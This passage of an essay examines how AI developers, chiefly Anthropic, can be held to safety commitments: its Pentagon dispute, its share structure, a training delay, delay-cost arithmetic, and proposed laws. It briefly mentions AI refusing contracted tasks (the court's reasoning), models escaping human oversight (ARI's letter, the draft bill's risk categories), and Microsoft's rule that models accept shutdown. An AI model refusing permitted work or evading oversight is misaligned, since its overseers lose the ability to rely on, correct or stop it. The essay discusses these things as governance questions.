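OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's refusal. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the deal also ruled out use for domestic mass surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits through existing law, its own technical safeguards and its staff. Altman later admitted that OpenAI had rushed the deal, and the company added clearer language about surveillance. The two companies' stated limits were similar, but Anthropic wanted its own explicit bans, while OpenAI relied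 more on existing law.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority's main reason, given by Judge Gregory Katsas, was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and within the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

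The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Some cooperation with the government continued despite the dispute, as Amodei joined Trump and other AI executives at the White House four days after the ruling.

The courts did not decide whether Anthropic had chosen the right limits. The Pentagon had a reasonable worry about depending on a supplier that might refuse a task in a crisis, but it could have chosen another supplier. That worry did not justify using a security label to punish the company for its public criticism, as the California judge found the Pentagon had done.

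### Why Anthropic refused

The contract itself was a small sacrifice. Its ceiling was $200 million over two years, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which was then running at about $14 billion a year. Most of Anthropic's customers were businesses with no military work. A company that depended on the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

But Anthropic's customer mix doesn't explain why it held out once the government threatened to blacklist it. Many large businesses also sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. If its leaders had seen a one-in-five chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss of $600 million would have been three times the value of the whole contract. On financial grounds alone, they should probably have accepted the terms or sought a compromise like OpenAI's.

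Reputation could have made up some of the difference. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store within days of the refusal, and employees at Google and OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's position. Anthropic attracts researchers with its mission, so it might also have lost some of them if it had given in. Its leaders could have foreseen some of this, but they could not have known that the public would take their side, and an angry president can do more damage than an increase in app users would offset.

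Anthropic's governance allowed the refusal but doesn't explain why the company refused. Protection from investors lets leaders act on their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. OpenAI's foundation did not stop the company from signing, and the Google founders' voting power did not preserve Google's ban on weapons work.

Conviction therefore best explains why Anthropic held out, and its customer mix best explains why it could afford to. The conviction was fairly narrow. Anthropic accepted most military uses and objected to autonomous weapons mainly on the grounds that the technology was not yet ready. In Weber's terms, this objection was closer to an ethic of responsibility, since better models could resolve it. The objection to mass surveillance was more a matter of principle, because more capable models would make surveillance worse.

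### The stock-market listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. It sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day at just over $97, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows.

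*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of share. Four of them largely determine who controls Anthropic and who profits from it.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
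| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' single Class F share lets them choose every director the trust does not, and issuing new shares cannot dilute it. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Until then, outside shareholders cannot win a vote against the founders, even if they think the company is doing badly.

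The trust is the main check on the founders. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust gets no share of Anthropic's profits, so unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it loses no money when it restrains the company.

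The trust's right to elect most of the directors is useful only if the trustees exercise it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October the trust controlled four of seven board seats but had left one empty since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could normally break a tie. There is also no public case of the trust overruling the founders. If it tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, employees might choose to follow him, a problem OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

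Few outsiders can enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and keep them throughout the lawsuit. If those shares made up only half of the company, a 10% holding would still have cost about $75 billion at the offer price. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties most likely to have agreed to any breach.

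Anthropic put about 847 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion, and has pledged to give away 80% of that wealth. These gifts could do a great deal of good, but the fund's shares carry no votes, so they give charities no influence over how Anthropic builds AI.

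The finances were less reassuring. In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the second quarter. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October prospectus listed $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. The November filing put future spending commitments at about $895 billion, which presumably includes those leases.

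Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The $81.3 billion it raised from the listing would cover 9% of that. The company can meet these commitments only if it keeps growing quickly or raises much more money. Shareholders have little power to vote down a safety measure, but the need to pay for these commitments will still put pressure on the company.

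### A delay that investors liked

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

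The six-week delay went further than anything Anthropic had promised. In June, according to Quartz (2026), the company had argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who led the field without giving society the time it needed for debate. It wanted several leading laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. The delay was a much smaller step than such a pause, but Anthropic took it alone.

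The delay is still weak evidence that the company will put safety before money. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that existing models stayed on sale and that the share price rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to cost much. Sharma proposes the harder test of working out in advance what a 90-day delay would do to a company that has already promised customers a new model. Losing even 10% of a quarter's revenue would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion, three times its third-quarter operating loss.

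### The case against Anthropic

Critics say that Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from a promise it never intended to keep in all circumstances. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that employees never said the commitments depended on rivals making similar ones. If they did, the commenter argues, the company should have said so prominently from the start. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepts part of this criticism. He writes in the post that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that.

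Anthropic's defenders reply that the exception was always in the text and that circumstances had changed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, condemns the retreat but thinks that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. That is a fair defence of how Anthropic made the change, but it does not restore the main benefit of a binding promise, which is that others can rely on it when keeping it becomes difficult. People who joined or supported the company because of the first policy have reason to trust the third version less.

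A second criticism concerns Anthropic's lobbying. In 2024 the company asked California to weaken an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and then said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2026 safety advocates called Anthropic's draft federal bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Officials in the Trump administration, by contrast, have accused the company of exaggerating dangers to obtain rules that would burden smaller competitors. Anthropic has also campaigned to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of the company's strongest rivals.

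Anthropic has called for stricter regulation over time. Amodei now wants frontier models to pass technical tests and audits, as aircraft do, and the government to block or reverse the release of those that fail. Such rules would bind Anthropic too. But a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford audits that a start-up cannot, so support for regulation does not by itself show that Anthropic is acting against its interests. Support for a rule that would have delayed one of its own products would be better evidence.

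The most general criticism is that Anthropic's mission always seems to require what would also make the company richer: building the best models to study them, selling them to influence rivals, and listing its shares to pay for computers. Sarah Kreps told Ortutay that AI companies live in "echo chambers" where people really believe that their work is good for humanity. In 2025 Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states despite his worries about enriching dictators, because it was hard to run a business on the principle of never benefiting a bad person.

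The criticism is partly right, but some of Anthropic's decisions do not fit it. The company held back Claude in 2022, refused the Pentagon's terms, and stopped serving companies under Chinese control, which it says cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The last decision fits its doctrine about China and also hurts potential competitors, so it is weaker evidence than the other two. On the evidence so far, Anthropic has given up income for its beliefs several times, but never enough to threaten its place among the leading AI developers.

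### Commercial success and safer AI

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, its listing was the largest ever, and it has kept attracting researchers from its rivals. This commercial success is strong evidence against the view that a stated mission must hold a company back. But customers may buy Claude simply because it writes good code, so the success is no evidence that AI as a whole has become safer.

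Anthropic tries to measure its effect on the world. Its first public benefit report (Anthropic, 2026) lists five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to making sure that everyone shares the benefits. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". She cites the more than 33,000 serious software flaws that people protecting computer systems have found with Claude, and health workers' use of it during an Ebola outbreak. These are real benefits, but a count of good uses leaves out the harms and cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed.

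The spread of safety policies is better evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 others that have since done so. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish similar plans. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because governments were also pressing companies for safety plans. Weaknesses can spread in the same way. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are less careful, OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

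Even if Anthropic has made every other developer more careful, the total risk may not have fallen. Suppose that without Anthropic there would be four leading developers, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total chance about 18.5%. If Anthropic's example reduced each developer's risk to 4%, but Anthropic became a fifth developer, also at 4%, the total would still be about 18.5%. It would be higher if Anthropic also made the others hurry, and lower if its research made them much safer. Nobody knows the real figures, and they can't be inferred from Anthropic's revenue or share price.

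## Checks that can hold an AI developer to its stated purpose

Anthropic chose its six-week delay itself, and no outsider could have required it. Sharma, who sits on an international committee for AI standards, suggests looking for three things before relying on a developer to stop when stopping is expensive: authority to pause, money to sustain a delay, and consequences for bypassing the rules.

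A company should write down who can stop a release, what evidence triggers a pause, what must change before work restarts, and who may overrule the decision. Anyone who overrules it should record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead first and explain later. If managers bypass a safeguard anyway, the matter should go promptly to a board committee, with penalties set out in advance. The company also needs enough money to follow its rules, a requirement that is easier to overlook.

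### What a 90-day delay costs

A hypothetical company shows how Sharma's 90-day test works. Its existing products bring in $300 million a month, and a new model would add $100 million. The company pays $250 million a month for computing, under contracts it cannot cancel, and $100 million for everything else. If it releases the model on time, it will make $50 million a month.

Now suppose the board delays the release by 90 days. Some customers leave, which reduces existing revenue to $280 million a month, so the company runs a loss of $70 million a month. It also refunds $90 million to customers who had paid in advance for the new model. Compared with releasing on time, the delay costs $450 million: $300 million in lost sales of the new model, $60 million from departing customers and the $90 million in refunds.

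The company's cash falls by $300 million, and a loan agreement requires it to keep at least $200 million in the bank. The longest delay it can afford, in months, is

(cash − minimum cash − refunds) / monthly loss

| Situation | Starting cash | Monthly loss | Cash after 90 days | Longest affordable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample cash | $600m | $70m | $300m | 133 days |
| Ample cash, but a rival releases a better model | $600m | $110m | $180m | 85 days |
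| Less cash | $400m | $70m | $100m | 47 days |
| Less cash, but $50m a month of computing can be cancelled | $400m | $20m | $250m | 165 days |

The board has the same formal right to pause in every row, but it can pause for the full 90 days only in the first and last. The last two rows differ because of a computing contract that executives probably signed long before anyone had a safety concern. A board that wants to be able to use its right to pause therefore has to consider that right when it approves such contracts.

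A company that can afford a delay may still be unwilling to accept one. The company in the first row would easily survive, but it would be $450 million worse off, and executives whose bonuses depend on that quarter's sales would have a reason to oppose the delay. Anthropic is in a similar position over short periods. The money from its stock-market listing would cover its third-quarter operating loss more than 100 times, so a shortage of cash would be a poor excuse for skipping a 90-day delay. Its much larger computing commitments would matter more in a pause lasting years.

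### What public benefit corporation law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to name a specific benefit in its charter. Directors must balance that benefit, shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. The law does not specify how much weight each should have. The company must report to shareholders on its progress at least every two years, using standards that its own board may choose.

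Shareholders can sue over this balancing duty if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, roughly a millionth of the company. Enforcing the agreement behind Anthropic's trust requires a 10% holding, so far fewer investors could do that.

A lawsuit accusing directors of neglecting the company's stated benefit would probably fail. A court will uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved. The stated benefit is usually too vague to help the people suing. Since an early revision, for example, Anthropic's incorporation documents have committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit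 of humanity", as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). Directors who released a risky model because they thought humanity would be better off with Anthropic in the lead could say that they had considered that benefit.

Members of the public, who are the most likely to object, also cannot sue to enforce the balancing duty. This is true even of people harmed by a model, though they may have other legal claims. Investors can sue, but they seldom want to when a company puts profit ahead of its purpose. The law is more useful as a defence for directors who give up profit, as Gadinis's Twitter example suggests.

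The status is not permanent either, because the directors can generally propose dropping it and shareholders with a majority of the votes can approve. At Anthropic, the founders hold just over half the votes on most matters, so the trust's power to elect most of the directors is a more important safeguard than the statute.

### Who can see a problem and who can stop it

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
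|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Accounts and published safety reports | Very little where founders control the votes, though they can sell |
| Trustees or a controlling foundation | What managers and directors tell them | They can replace directors, and OpenAI's foundation can halt a release |
| Staff | Unreleased models, failed tests and internal arguments | Nothing formally, but a company cannot operate if most of them leave |
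| Auditors | Whatever the company or the law opens to them | Nothing, unless a law attaches consequences to their findings |
| The state | What companies must report and what its own evaluators find | Whatever the law permits, up to a ban |

Staff see the most but have the least formal power. At Cutter and Boeing, warnings from people who had seen the danger did not change the decision. Whistleblower protection laws help, and IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that these protections appear both in state AI laws and in a federal proposal of June 2026. But staff are a check only on what they think is wrong. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed.

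Auditors can be independent of the staff's loyalties, but companies usually choose and pay them. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters. Under the usual system, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. In a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more accurately, and the plants they inspected polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous, so an AI auditor would have even more room to please a client.

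Even an honest audit before release can miss what people later do with a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes several ways in which a system can become more capable without any change to the underlying model. Users can give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to better tools, or combine it with restricted data. One small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, matched larger reasoning models after researchers had it generate and combine many attempts at each problem. The paper recommends supplementing tests of models with monitoring after release and with rules for the organisations that supply the models. DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate it, but this recommendation would increase oversight of companies like DeepMind.

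### The White House Accord and existing law

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. The accord covered internal controls, audits and board oversight but set no dates.

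The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

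These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They also do little to satisfy Sharma's test, because a company could keep to every date in the accord, receive a damning audit and release the model anyway. The accord could still be useful if it leads to firmer rules, since a regulator will find it easier to supervise companies that already have safety teams and auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

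Some laws already bind AI developers, whatever their leaders believe. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks.

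The American penalties are small, however. IAPP reports that the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while the federal proposal of June 2026 would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. The invented company would save $450 million by skipping its 90-day delay. A $3 million fine would hardly reduce that gain, and even $1 million a day for 90 days would take back only a fifth of it. If regulators caught half of all violations, a fine would have to exceed $900 million to make skipping the delay unprofitable on average. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the cost of breaking the law, but only if somebody discovered the violation.

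### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

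| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for unintended actions that models take against other people |

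The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closest to passing Sharma's test. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as wanting rules under which "Americans’ safety never depends on a company’s promise", and also mentions civil penalties.

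The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, around the end of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in mid-2027. The bill also had only one Republican sponsor, Maloy. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had more Republican support, but its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not joined Trahan's revision.

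Any of these laws would also depend on the regulator's resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, under which the government's AI testing centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, developers could release the model anyway. If the centre could finish six evaluations a quarter and developers submitted ten models, four would be released without a completed evaluation. Requiring a completed evaluation before release would prevent this, but an understaffed regulator could then delay safe products for months.

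### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Evaluators would register with the department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

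*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft for letting evaluators work without a licence and certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the easiest and cheapest audits, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that this is a serious risk. Hashim also objects that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving it available. Another of Hashim's criticisms is that the draft would override some state laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, while giving the Commerce Department no power to write stricter standards later.

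*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had been advocating them since June. Hashim grants that the draft improved on the original FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

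Anthropic had good reason to want courts involved, because a federal judge had found that one of the Pentagon's actions against it was unlawful retaliation. But a law could protect companies from abuse without making the government win in court before it acts. For example, it could let the regulator stop a release for 30 days and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The draft protected Anthropic from a hostile government more carefully than it protected the public from a dangerous model. Adam Smith advised that any law proposed by businesspeople "ought always to be listened to with great precaution", and his advice still applies when the company has a safety mission.

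### Slowing down together

In the example of the 90-day delay, a rival's new model cut the longest pause the company could afford from 133 days to 85. If every rival had paused too, the company would have kept its existing customers, lost only $50 million a month, and been able to wait 186 days. Each developer might therefore prefer a joint pause to a race, but none wants to stop alone. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, calls this a collective action problem and lists ways to cooperate, from testing each other's models to agreeing to pause at certain danger thresholds.

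Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint pause by AI developers. They would lose less business by pausing together than alone because customers would have nowhere better to go, but that lack of choice is the kind of harm the law exists to prevent. American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. People who win private antitrust suits can also collect three times their losses.

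On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to AP. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Similar statements from several executives are not normally enough to prove an agreement, so the case may be hard to win. But even a weak suit can lead company lawyers to advise against meeting about safety.

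Supporters of an exemption say this uncertainty deters even cooperation that would be legal. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Congress has made limited exceptions before. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have faced only ordinary damages if a court finds that the venture broke antitrust law, and the court must weigh the venture's benefits. Felstead proposes building on such laws, or having regulators publish guidance on what they will allow.

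Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that it would shelter a cartel. The largest developers could agree on safety rules that smaller competitors could not afford, or delay a better product and call the delay caution. Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

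The experts' position seems right for sharing test methods and accident reports, which need not reduce what companies sell. But guidance from regulators would not stop customers from suing over a joint pause. The government could instead require the slowdown by law, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. Companies can lobby together for such a law without breaking antitrust rules. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pause, although an American law would not bind laboratories in China.

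### Should anyone rely on leaders' convictions?

Until laws like these take effect, the decision to stop a dangerous model will often rest with the people who built it. This is the main argument for wanting leaders with strong convictions. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms although no law required it to. Schiff (2026) admits in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed to regulate social media and could fail again with AI.

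The opposing argument is that people who are sure they are right are dangerous when nobody can overrule them. In a coalition letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) says that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The signatories cite incidents in which models escaped human oversight. Even sincere leaders may dismiss critics as ignorant and accept each risk as necessary for a greater good. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder, whether they want to be careful or have become convinced that only winning the AI race can save the world.

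Governments make terrible mistakes, and officials can misuse their power over a company, but courts, elections and a free press give outsiders ways to expose and reverse what a government does. The founders of a private company face only the checks the law imposes or that they have accepted.

A company can make use of conviction without trusting it completely by requiring several reviewers to approve each release. Suppose each of three reviewers misses a real danger 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. False alarms also become more common. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they will hold up 27% of them. The calculation fails if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as people hired for their shared beliefs may well do. At least one reviewer should therefore come from outside the company and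 be independent of the founders.

Leaders can write limits into their products without a founding mission. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

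Microsoft has an obvious commercial reason for these limits, since businesses will not give an AI system access to their accounts if they cannot stop it. When customers and safety advocates want the same thing, a pragmatic developer can adopt much the same rules as one acting on conviction. But customers have less reason to care about harm to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code will be a stronger check if Microsoft also names who must withhold a profitable model that violates it.
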